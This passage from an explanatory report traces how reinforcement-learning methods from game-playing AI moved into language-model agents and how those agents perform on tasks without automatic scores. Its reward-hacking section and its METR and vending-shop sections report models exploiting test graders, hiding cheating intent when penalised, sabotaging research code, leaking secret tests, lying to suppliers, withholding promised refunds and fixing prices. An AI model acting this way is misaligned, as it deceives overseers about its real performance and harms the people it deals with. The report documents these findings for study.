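3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group and calculates an advantage, A.
4. As in SPIRAL, training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less so.

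The formula for the advantage is

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose all 16 answers have the right format, but only four are correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage rises to 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question because the scores don't differ.

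The group mean does the same job as SPIRAL's running average of past games, but it comes from fresh attempts at the same question. This is also why DeepSeek didn't need a second large network to estimate how well the model should be doing, as many earlier systems had. The full method, called group relative policy optimization, maximises the average of

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A] − βD

ρ is the answer's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps that ratio within set limits. If ε is 0.2, a good answer gets no further credit once it is 1.2 times as probable as before, so one lucky answer can't change the model too much in a single update. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, much like the penalty in Diplodocus. Diplodocus used the same human model as its reference throughout, while DeepSeek replaced its reference with the latest version of the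 model every 400 steps. The penalty slowed R1-Zero's drift away from human writing but didn't prevent it.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. Its score on AIME 2024, the high-school competition that Stratagem also used as a test, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the final score as 71.0%, the number in DeepSeek's first release. Both scores are well above the average human competitor's. R1-Zero also began to write much longer solutions in which it checked its work and tried other approaches, though nobody had given it examples of this.

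R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which could already solve some of these problems, whereas AlphaZero started from scratch. If DeepSeek-V3-Base had a 15.6% chance on every question, 93% of its groups of 16 answers would contain at least one correct answer. A network that hadn't read anything would almost always produce groups of 16 wrong answers, whose advantages would all be zero. Zichen Liu and colleagues also found in 2025 that DeepSeek-V3-Base sometimes stopped to correct itself before any reinforcement learning, so R1-Zero probably didn't invent that habit.

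R1-Zero was not a good general assistant either. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore built the final model, R1, in four stages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) summarises them. The model first imitated a small set of readable examples, then trained on checkable problems with reinforcement learning. Next, it imitated about 800,000 samples that combined its own best solutions with other kinds of writing. A second round of reinforcement learning added reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which made its answers easier to read but slightly lowered its performance.

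According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1*, DeepSeek got better results from small models by training them to copy R1's reasoning than by putting them through the same reinforcement learning as R1. GameSmith's small models also gained most of their improvement from a teacher. The teacher still has to be trained, and R1's training required problems with checkable answers.

### New ability or better aim?

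In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University questioned whether this kind of training gives a model any new ability. They let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if at least one attempt was correct. If a model's chance of success on each try is p, its chance of solving the problem within k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one try per problem, its average success rate has risen from 11% to 45%. With 256 tries per problem, the pretrained model almost certainly solves both, while the model after reinforcement learning still solves only the first.

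Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, the trained models solved more problems than the originals when given only a few tries, but fewer when given many. The researchers concluded that training had made the models better at choosing among approaches they already had, and had sometimes narrowed their range. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, could add new approaches.

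Some of those late successes could have been luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied that a solution should count only if its reasoning is also correct, and by that standard the trained models stayed ahead even with many tries. But luck doesn't fully explain the successes, because Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where it is hardly possible to guess a working program. They also checked some of the hardest mathematics problems by hand and found valid solutions from the original models.

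Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia gave a different reply in 2025. They suspected that most training runs were too short and too narrow, so they trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original failed however many attempts it was given. Failing several hundred times doesn't prove that the original could never succeed, but an ability that appears less often than that is of little use. A method that makes it dependable is therefore a practical improvement.

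Dependability may be most of what matters for agents. In the ten-click booking, an agent that makes the right click 80% of the time completes 11% of the bookings, while one that is right 99% of the time completes 90%. Even if Yue and colleagues are right about where the ability comes from, reinforcement learning could still turn an agent that works in a demonstration into one that is reliable enough to use.

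### How game methods moved into mathematics and code

Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. Other systems borrow less from it, but all those in the table replace a game's result with something else a program can check.

| System | What counts as a move | What decides the score | Where new challenges come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | A step in a formal proof | A proof checker | Translated problems and variations on them |
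| AlphaEvolve | A change to a program | A program written for the task | People who choose the task |
| Absolute Zero | An answer to a programming puzzle | Running the code | The model itself |
| Self-play SWE-RL | A change to real software | Tests | The model itself |

AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's loop of search and learning. Its equivalent of a board position is a statement that still needs proof, and the language model suggests steps towards proving it. Some steps split the statement into several parts, and the system must prove all of them, much as a chess player needs an answer to every reply. DeepMind used a language model to turn about a million problems written in ordinary language into many millions of formal ones. A poor translation could still be useful practice, because the system could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

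At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest. People first translated the problems by hand, and the system needed up to three days for some of them, while contestants get nine hours in total. For hard problems, it generated many variations of each and trained on those before returning to the original. In 2025, an advanced version of Gemini reached gold-medal standard in ordinary language and within the normal time limit. Hassabis describes its approach as inspired by AlphaGo, but it didn't need a formal proof checker during the competition. Exact rules evidently helped models learn mathematics, but models don't always need them to solve problems.

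AlphaEvolve, from 2025, is more loosely related. Gemini models propose changes to a program, a separate program measures how well each version works, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. The language models don't learn from this process. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. It works well on such problems because a computer can count the multiplications and check the result exactly. It can't be used on a problem until someone has written the program that measures success.

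Andrew Zhao and colleagues removed the human supply of problems in Absolute Zero, also from 2025. One language model invents small programming puzzles and then tries to solve them. It may have to predict what a program will output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A computer runs the code to check each answer. As a solver, the model earns a reward for being right. As an inventor, it earns

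1 − s, if s is between 0 and 1, or nothing if s is exactly 0 or 1

where s is the share of its own attempts that succeed. A puzzle that it solves twice in eight attempts earns 0.75, but one that it always or never solves earns nothing. This keeps the puzzles close to the limit of what the model can do, which is what a matched opponent does in chess. A model with 7 billion adjustable numbers, already pretrained on code, improved by about 10 points on average across tests of programming and mathematics. It had no training problems written by people, apart from one trivial program to start from.

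A model that sets its own problems may also set bad ones. Li and colleagues see an advantage in games because the rules decide the reward, so the model that invents a challenge can't influence it. Absolute Zero gets some of the same protection by running the code.

In December 2025, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues at Meta applied self-play to software repair. In their system, Self-play SWE-RL, one copy of a model inserts a bug into a real program and supplies tests that expose it. Another copy tries to repair the program using those tests. The trained model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from open-source projects. It also did better than a version trained on bug reports from people. This is a form of transfer, because the benchmark describes bugs in ordinary language and the self-play training didn't. But both tasks involve repairing code, and people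 had written all the software that the model practised on.

### Practice in software and on the web

Coding agents are more often trained on past bug fixes than through self-play. An engineer restores a program to its state before a bug was fixed and keeps the tests that failed before the fix and passed after it. The agent tries to fix the bug, and can read files, edit them and run commands. At the end, a program runs the tests and assigns a reward. Each attempt takes place in a sealed copy of the project, which the engineer can delete and recreate.

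OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent in a similar way, but with a browser and other tools as well as code. Edward Sun, who worked on it, says the team used the same reinforcement learning as for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The team gave the model hard tasks and a virtual computer, and rewarded it for finishing tasks correctly and efficiently. They didn't tell it when to use each tool. At times they ran hundreds of thousands of virtual computers at once, all using the internet. Some training runs failed, and websites went down, which isn't a problem for a program learning Go.

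WebRL, a smaller experiment published by Zehan Qi and colleagues in 2024, shows the difference that pretraining makes. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion adjustable numbers to use copies of websites, including a shop and a forum. When the model failed at a task, the system generated new tasks based on that failure. The model's success rate rose from 4.8% to 42.4%. The starting rate was low, but it was enough for reinforcement learning to begin. A separate language model classified each practice attempt as a success or failure, so even this automatic score involved some judgement.

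More training on the same tasks eventually stops helping. RLVE, a 2026 conference paper by Zhiyuan Zeng and colleagues, compared this with training on new kinds of task. The team built 400 environments that generate problems, check the answers and adjust the difficulty to the model. Training on all 400 raised the average score of a small model, which had already been through long reinforcement learning, by 3.37 points on six reasoning tests. Continuing the model's original training raised it by only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times as much computation.

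That comparison favours the new environments, because the model had already learned most of what the old problems could teach it. A model at an earlier stage might have gained more from extra computation. Other work supports the same conclusion, however. In GameSmith, Li and colleagues compared full training on 29 families of games with full training on SPIRAL's three, and four models scored 1.6 to 5.9 points higher with the larger collection. Some of this lead came from a better training method. When they used SPIRAL's method for both collections, the lead shrank to 0.2 points on Qwen3-4B-Base but was still 3.2 points on Qwen3-8B-Base.

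Researchers have also started to generate environments for office-style agents. In 2026, Zhaoyang Wang and colleagues presented 1,000 artificial environments based on everyday situations, with about 35 tools each. Every environment has a database, so a program can check what the agent changed. Clark's forecast about environments was therefore roughly right, but reaching this point also required an enormous static dataset of human text.

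### When no program can check the answer

For tasks with no test to run on the answer, such as writing a condolence letter, developers use reward models or have another language model grade the answer. Both methods bring back human judgement, though less directly. To train R1 for helpfulness, DeepSeek used its own model V3 to compare pairs of answers instead of collecting new human comparisons. It ran each comparison four times with the answers in random order and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear enough difference.

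In the second round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that training longer with them may teach the model to get high scores without giving better answers. For this reason, DeepSeek used no reward models for mathematics and code.

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had measured the problem in 2022. They trained models against one reward model and then used a larger, more trusted one to measure the real quality of the answers. For reinforcement learning, real quality followed the curve

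R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the divergence between the trained model and the original. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, quality rises until d is about 2.7, then falls, and by 7.4 the whole gain has disappeared. The score that the model trains on keeps rising for much of this time, so a developer who watches only that score won't notice. A larger reward model delayed the decline.

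A rubric can make the judgement more precise by dividing it into small questions. For a medical answer, it might award 5 points for recommending urgent care, 3 for asking about medication and 2 for using plain language. A language model checks each item, and an answer that satisfies the first and last gets 7 of the 10 points, a reward of 0.7. Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI tested this approach in 2025. On a set of medical conversations, models trained with their best version scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than models trained with a single overall mark from a language model. But a language model also grades that test using rubrics, so part of the gain may come from the similarity between the training and the test.

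Vijay Viswanathan and colleagues got a smaller but broader improvement by training a model with 7 billion parameters using checklists made from each user's instructions. The model improved on all five of their tests, by 3 to 6 points on three of them. None of the reward models they tried for comparison improved results on every test.

These results show that reinforcement learning doesn't depend on an exact checker. Sun makes the broader claim that OpenAI can reliably train the model to do better at any task it can grade. His team's tasks included long research reports, which have no single right answer. The quality of the grading then limits how much the model can improve, and a grader that a person finds convincing may still reward bad answers when the model makes millions of attempts to score well.

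### How agents learn to exploit the score

Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever raises its score, whether or not the developer wanted it. In December 2016, OpenAI described an agent it had trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It drove in circles there, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and scored about 20% more than human players on average.

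Under DeepSeek's formula, such a shortcut can quickly become common. Suppose a model makes 15 honest attempts at a programming task, five of which pass the tests, and one attempt that passes by exploiting a flaw in the tests. Six of the 16 attempts get the reward, so each of those six, including the shortcut, has an advantage of 1.29, and each failure has −0.77. The honest attempts average −0.09 because most of them fail. Training therefore makes the shortcut more likely and honest work, on the whole, slightly less likely.

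Chess and Go largely avoid this problem because winning the game is the goal. In software, passing the tests only suggests that the program works. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had tried to exploit the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of research tasks. It did so in fewer than 1% of attempts at a larger set of tasks, which METR thinks is partly because the model could see the whole scoring program only in the research tasks. METR observed this behavior in evaluations, not during training, but behavior that is rewarded in training is likely to appear in evaluations too.

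Language models used as graders have their own weaknesses. Karpathy recalls that one model's reward for solving mathematics problems suddenly jumped to a perfect score because its answers had turned into nonsense that the grader happened to rate as correct.

Punishing a model for visible signs of cheating can make the cheating harder to detect. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a model penalised for writing about its intention to exploit the tests often kept exploiting them but stopped mentioning it. Later that year, Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to behave badly in other ways, including sabotaging research code. Fixing flaws in the tests is safer, but developers have to find them before the model does.

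### Which of the five features the recipe used

The modern recipe relies most clearly on tasks that are easy to repeat. R1-Zero wrote millions of answers during training, and training ChatGPT agent required huge numbers of virtual computers. Pretrained models needed less practice than models learning from scratch, but no developer described here trained a leading agent on only a few hundred attempts.

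Every stage of large-scale reinforcement learning also used automatic scores. These came from sources ranging from exact proof checkers to reward models that imitate human preferences, so the scoring had to be automatic, but people could set the standard. Models could train longer on more exact scores before they started to exploit them.

Fixed rules helped in training today's general agents, but they could be partly replaced. Code runs by exact rules, and saved copies of websites don't change. But OpenAI also trained its agent on the live internet, where the rules change without notice, and accepted that this would make training less stable.

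A closed set of moves mattered less for training general agents than for training game-playing AI. A language model builds its answers from a fixed vocabulary, but nobody lists the possible programs, proofs or reports in advance. Pretraining makes the huge number of possibilities manageable because the model starts by trying things a person might plausibly write.

The training recipe mostly left out a matched opponent. Absolute Zero and self-play software repair kept a form of one, but R1-Zero had none. Like self-play, these systems give the model tasks that it solves some of the time. DeepSeek's formula requires such tasks, because the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all succeed or all fail.

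The training record doesn't show whether agents could have become this capable without checkable tasks. Assistants trained mainly on human text and preferences, such as the first version of ChatGPT, were poor at long tasks, and agents improved greatly after companies added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. But pretraining, computing power and the software around the models improved during the same years, and no company has published a comparison that holds those constant.

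## How agents perform on work that has no automatic score

If agents depend on structure, they should do worse on less structured tasks. Comparing a coding test with a day of office work can't show this, because the two differ in too many other ways. A fairer method changes only one thing, such as whether a program or a person judges the same piece of code. METR, the non-profit that found o3 exploiting its scoring, has come closest to doing this, although its best-known measurement uses only tasks that a program can score.

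### Longer tasks and messier tasks

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, compared agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. They timed skilled people on tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, then fitted a curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the time people need for a task, and β sets how sharply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose h is one hour, β is 0.6, and the logarithms are base 2. The agent then completes 77% of 15-minute tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

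The best agents' time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but some doublings may be much harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. An agent therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

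The tasks also suited the way companies train agents. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, points out that a program could score all of them, and that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks.

Kwa and colleagues knew this and tried to measure how much it mattered. Two contractors and a researcher scored the longer tasks for "messiness", giving one point for each of 16 kinds present. For example, a task got a point if the agent couldn't easily reset it, if the environment changed while the agent did nothing, or if the agent had no ready way to check its answer. The average was 3.2 points, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

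Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8.1% lower than expected for the task's length. Messiness explained a quarter of the variation in success rates that length did not. If this trend continued, a research-paper task rated 9 for messiness would have a success rate 47% lower than an average task of the same length, but nobody has data on tasks that messy.

On tasks that take people less than an hour, agents' success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, both for the cleaner tasks and for the messier ones. If agents could learn only the skills that tidy environments are suited to training, their progress on messy tasks should have slowed or stalled. Kwa and colleagues found no evidence of either.

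These ratings only partly match the five features of structure. Losing the ability to reset a task is much like losing easy repetition, and a changing environment makes the rules less fixed. But every task kept its scoring program, so the study can't show what happens without one. The study also counts an opponent who exploits the agent's mistakes as a kind of mess. An opponent of matched strength helps a program learn, but makes a task harder for an agent that hasn't trained on it.

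METR's researchers also read records of the agents' attempts and found that the agents struggled without unit tests or similar feedback to show whether a solution was right. Two of the hardest tasks for their length involved guessing a hidden function when each probe was penalized. These findings date from early 2025. GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3, which also requires agents to find hidden rules and counts every action they take.

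### Code that passes its tests

In August 2025, METR studied how much passing a test shows about the quality of an agent's code. Its *Research Update* (2025) describes how staff checked the code by hand for missing functions, tests and documentation, and for poor formatting. According to *METR Research Update*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, the agents often wrote code that worked but could not be used without changes. A commenter there warns against relying on the exact numbers, because the study covered only 18 tasks.

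A larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used better judges. Four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 pieces of code that five models had written to fix 95 of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each piece into their project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its code approved scored 50%.

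Even after this correction, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. About half of the code that passed the tests wasn't good enough to accept. Sometimes the maintainers objected only to the style, but in other cases the code broke something else or didn't fix the bug. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than Anthropic's models did.

The maintainers and the tests judged the same code, so the 24-point gap measures how far the tests overstated the agents' ability. Any drop in ability on work without a score would be in addition to that gap. METR doesn't claim that the agents can't write acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems.

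The study gives only weak evidence that agents are improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. The maintainers' score rose by 9.6 points a year less than the test score (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1). The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

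Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write tests to check one particular change to a program, so a different solution that works equally well may fail them. METR looked for such cases among 27 bugs and found one.

A more serious problem appeared when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted the source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways:

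| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, which equals more than two and a half years of progress at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. A program scored every attempt exactly, but a person still had to decide which scores were legitimate, and the whole gap comes from that decision. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of what Sol can do.

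### Freelance projects and office documents

The Remote Labor Index uses human judges instead of a scoring program. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected freelance projects that clients had paid for, including animations, floor plans, data analysis and product designs. The professionals needed a median of 11.5 hours, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and the judges compare its work with the professional's. The main result, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

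When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent managed this on six of 240 projects (2.5%). Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 managed it on 38 (15.8%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1%, which was based on only 218 of the projects.

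Some of this gain came from giving the agents more resources. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer agents a full computer desktop with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual amount. These additions make the results harder to compare with those from 2025, but they also show that an agent can use another model's criticism to improve work that no program can score.

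The Center for AI Safety then tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent. It adjusted this judge until it agreed with people about older models, then tested it on newer ones:

| Models | Automation rate, human judges | Automation rate, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models together | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. But it overestimated the two new models by a factor of two to three, probably because judging this work takes the same skills as doing it. In a project to redesign a bathroom, for example, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to notice this.

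At almost the same time, in September 2025, OpenAI's GDPval gave much more favourable results. It consists of tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing who produced which. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, beat the professional in 47% of comparisons, though OpenAI counted ties in that figure. OpenAI claimed 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

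People judged the work in both tests, so the lack of an automatic score can't explain why the result was 47% on GDPval and 2.5% on the other. One explanation, from Windfall Trust, is that GDPval gives detailed instructions, while real clients leave a lot unsaid. The kind of work also differs. GDPval mostly asks for documents, spreadsheets and slides, which a language model can produce more easily than an animated film with a soundtrack.

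More recent results on GDPval are harder to interpret. The newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a rating of 1861 for Opus 5 on a version run by the company Artificial Analysis, over 100 points higher than Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of direct comparisons. But the rating only compares models with one another, so it doesn't measure how often Opus 5 matches a professional.

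Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both tests to correlate with real usefulness. They also warn that even a very high score wouldn't mean that an agent could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are well-defined and largely self-contained, with somebody having already decided what needs doing and collected the files.

### A simulated shop and a real one

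Running a shop involves deciding what to do next for weeks or months. In February 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in business, released Vending-Bench, a simulation of this work. An agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep a vending machine. It has to find suppliers by email, order stock and set prices. A formula determines what customers buy, and the score is what the business is worth at the end.

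Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the same task made $844. But Claude's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. In another run, a model decided its business had closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime.

A month later, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The experiment, Project Vend, lasted about a month, and the shop lost money. Staff talked the agent into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. It also didn't accept a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells for about $15.

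The two shops tested different models with different tools, so this isn't a controlled experiment. But the difference in customers probably mattered a lot. The simulated customers followed a formula and couldn't argue, while many of the real ones worked at an AI company and enjoyed seeing what they could get away with.

Later in 2025, newer models ran the shop with better tools and mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credited much of this to fixed procedures, such as making the agent look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. These procedures in effect put some structure back into the job. But the agent could still be fooled. When The Wall Street Journal tried a similar shop in its newsroom, journalists persuaded the agent to give stock away, and the shop lost more than $1,000.

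Andon Labs has since made the simulation harder, with suppliers that overcharge or fail to deliver. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 earned an average of about $8,000 in a simulated year. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. It instructed the agent to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and Opus 4.6 promised refunds that it never paid and lied to suppliers. In a version with several competing shops, it also arranged with its rivals to fix prices. These tactics raised its score but might have exposed a real owner to legal action.

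### More code, but not as much more software

Companies rarely have an agent do a whole job alone. More often the agent does part of the work and a person supplies the judgement, so another way to test the agent's value is to measure what the two produce together.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a matching increase in downloads. The gap could arise because much of the new code needed repair before anyone could use it, as in METR's study of maintainers. But it could also arise with perfect code if people still needed as long as before to review it, decide what to build and find users.

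METR had found an even worse result in early 2025, when experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. It has since had trouble repeating the study with newer agents. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that developers kept some work out of the study because they expected AI to speed it up. Many also run several agents at once, so time per task no longer measures how much they get done. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to current agents, and no comparable measurement has replaced it yet.

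Research is an even harder test because nobody knows the right answer in advance. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published by Kirgis and others in July 2026, tested Claude Opus 4.8 agents on questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

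That split fits the idea that agents are strongest where a computer gives feedback, since no error message appears when an experiment doesn't answer the question. But two cases are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The original authors had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them stricter when judging others.

### Persuasion without a rulebook

The clearest evidence that agents don't need structured rules comes from conversation, which has neither fixed rules nor a closed set of moves. If agents needed these features, we would expect them to be bad at persuasion.

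Agents can be very good at work that has no automatic score, such as persuasion. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and others, from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Persuasion has some structure, because researchers can count donations or ask people their opinions before and after an attempt to persuade them. Developers can also train models on these reactions. An earlier study (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive. One method used a reward model to choose the most convincing of several replies.

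A conversation is also short, takes place in text and needs little outside background, and the model has read many arguments during pretraining. A conversation is easier than running a shop in these respects, even though its rules are far vaguer than those of chess. So a lack of clear rules doesn't by itself make a task hard for an agent, and something else must help explain the failures in shops and research.

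### What else changes when structure fades

Task length is one possible explanation for some of the 8.1%. In METR's study, the messier tasks were also longer, and very few tasks were both short and messy. Kwa and colleagues corrected for length, but they assumed that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of length, and Nguyen and Fithian found that it doesn't.

Outside software, task length may not be the right thing to correct for. On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success rate was no lower on projects that took professionals longer. According to the Center for AI Safety, agents still cannot transcribe a piece of music, which a musician can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours.

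Unwritten context seems to matter more. Kwa and colleagues gave five problems from METR's own software to its maintainers, to outside contractors and to three models from 2024. On the tasks they could compare, the contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would suggest, and much worse than the maintainers' times would.

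An agent with a one-hour horizon may fail at a job that a colleague does in ten minutes, because the colleague already knows how the parts of the project fit together. METR's simplest task for maintainers, writing short comments across ten files, took them less than five minutes, but the models failed in about 30 attempts. The models had more knowledge of the tools than the contractors did, but had trouble with the wider context of the project. Game-playing programs didn't have this difficulty because everything relevant to a chess move is on the board or in the record of the game.

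Grading is also less reliable when tasks are less structured. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the human-written fixes that their projects had previously accepted. When METR had people grade solutions to its own five problems, the correlation between different maintainers' scores was 88 to 91%, but between contractors' scores it was only 50 to 60%. A low score may therefore reflect poor work or a strict grader. Random disagreement between graders also makes it harder to tell good agents from poor ones, so it can hide progress.

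METR's researchers chose the 16 factors in the messiness ratings partly because they expected those factors to cause problems for the agents of the time. Kwa and colleagues warn that this bias may make messiness look more harmful to performance than it is, especially for models released much later.

One small experiment avoided most of these problems by changing a single task, in which the agent had to find a fact in a collection of documents. In the original version, the question named the report to look in, and the files had sensible names. The messy version left out the report's name and gave the files meaningless names. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact name in the question, which differed slightly from the name in the report, and guessed when it found nothing. Without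 a name to go on, it searched more widely and found the answer more often. With only about a hundred runs, some of that gain could be luck, but there was no sign that the changes made the task harder for o1, as they did for people.

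## What leading researchers conclude, and how their predictions have held up

No experiment has yet compared a general agent that practised on structured tasks with an equally capable one that didn't, so the opinions of people who build agents are worth considering. Opinions are weaker evidence than measurements, because nobody else can check how an expert weighed the evidence. But these researchers have seen many unpublished experiments fail, and some made predictions long enough ago to compare with what happened.

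### Hassabis wants both

Hassabis expects general AI to combine a model of the world, like the one Gemini builds from text, images, sound and video, with search and planning like AlphaGo's. He also expects it to use specialised tools. For example, a system that needed a protein's structure could run DeepMind's AlphaFold instead of predicting the structure itself.

His main evidence that search adds something is "Move 37", from AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Dean (2026) reports in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that DeepMind's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would have played it. AlphaGo began by imitating people, so its search and self-play must have taken it beyond them. However, DeepMind had picked a problem that suited the method. ITPro's *'A definitive preview of the AI era'* quotes Thore Graepel, a member of the AlphaGo team, as saying Go seemed the perfect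 challenge because such simple rules lead to such complex play.

The connection between AlphaGo and scientific work is also looser than people often assume. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had already worked out, and it used neither self-play nor tree search. Kim's newspaper column *Sand vs. protein* nevertheless describes AlphaFold as an extension of AlphaGo's reinforcement learning. Hassabis is more careful, saying that AlphaGo's win convinced him the technology was ready for scientific problems.

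He doesn't specify which of AlphaGo's techniques Gemini uses. If he means reinforcement learning, nearly every leading developer agrees with him, but the evidence for tree search is weaker. DeepSeek tried a search like AlphaGo's while developing R1 and gave it up, because a model has far more ways to continue a text than a player has chess moves, and because DeepSeek couldn't train a good enough network to judge half-finished answers.

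Planning, in the looser sense of thinking for longer before answering, did carry over from games. Noam Brown built the poker program Libratus, then worked on Cicero and on OpenAI's o1. In a 2024 talk, he said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds per hand had helped as much as making its model 100,000 times larger. o1 also does better when it thinks for longer, although it writes out its reasoning instead of searching a tree of moves.

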